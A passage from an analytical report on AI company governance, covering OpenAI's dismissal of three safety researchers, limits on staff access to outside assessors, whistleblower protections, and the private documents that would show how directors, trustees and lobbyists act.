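That last gap bears on a dispute at OpenAI. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said that talking to METR was his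 job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job includes briefing an evaluator can still share material that the company has good reason to protect. A company can also enforce a genuine rule more harshly against people whose views it finds inconvenient. To judge between the two accounts, an outsider would need the messages to METR, the policy in force at the time, and examples of how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke it, none of which is public.

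The dismissals came five weeks before the embedded assessors' terms, which still do not let staff approach an assessor freely. NPR reports that if an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI may need this rule to protect its secrets, but it means a worried employee cannot count on talking to Apollo in confidence.

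When Anthropic listed its shares, its employees gained further protection under a federal law that forbids listed companies to retaliate against staff who report suspected securities fraud. Such fraud could include a seriously misleading account of the company's safety practices in a filing.

### Documents that would reveal more

Evaluators, state officials and the FTC are all now examining how AI models behave and how the companies control them. Nobody outside the companies has a comparable brief to examine how directors vote, whether trustees object to a contract, or what lobbyists ask for in private. Lobbying reports show totals and topics, and Anthropic's trust agreement, public since October, shows what the trustees may do. Several documents would fill the larger gaps:

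- **Anthropic's board minutes and its correspondence with the trustees.** Those from February to April 2026 would show whether anyone besides the managers influenced the refusal of the Pentagon's terms, the weaker promise to pause, and the restricted release of Mythos.
- **The Safety and Security Committee's two requests for delay.** The models, dates and reasons would allow a rough estimate of what the delays cost OpenAI.
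- **The contract that gives the committee its right of approval.** Its wording would settle how far the committee's authority extends beyond releases.
- **OpenAI's records on the Cerebras purchase.** They would show whether anyone who owned Cerebras shares took part in the decision.
- **The companies' private comments on draft laws.** Comparing them with public statements would be the best test of lobbying aims.
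- **The donor list of Build American AI and the internal budget of Public First Action.** The list would show whether any AI company paid for the campaign against state laws, and the budget whether Anthropic's gifts freed other money for elections.

The people who hold most of these documents have reasons to keep them private. Comments on draft laws are the most likely to become public, as OpenAI's requests in Brussels did, because the officials who received them have copies. American states also have public records laws, although many exempt some legislative papers.
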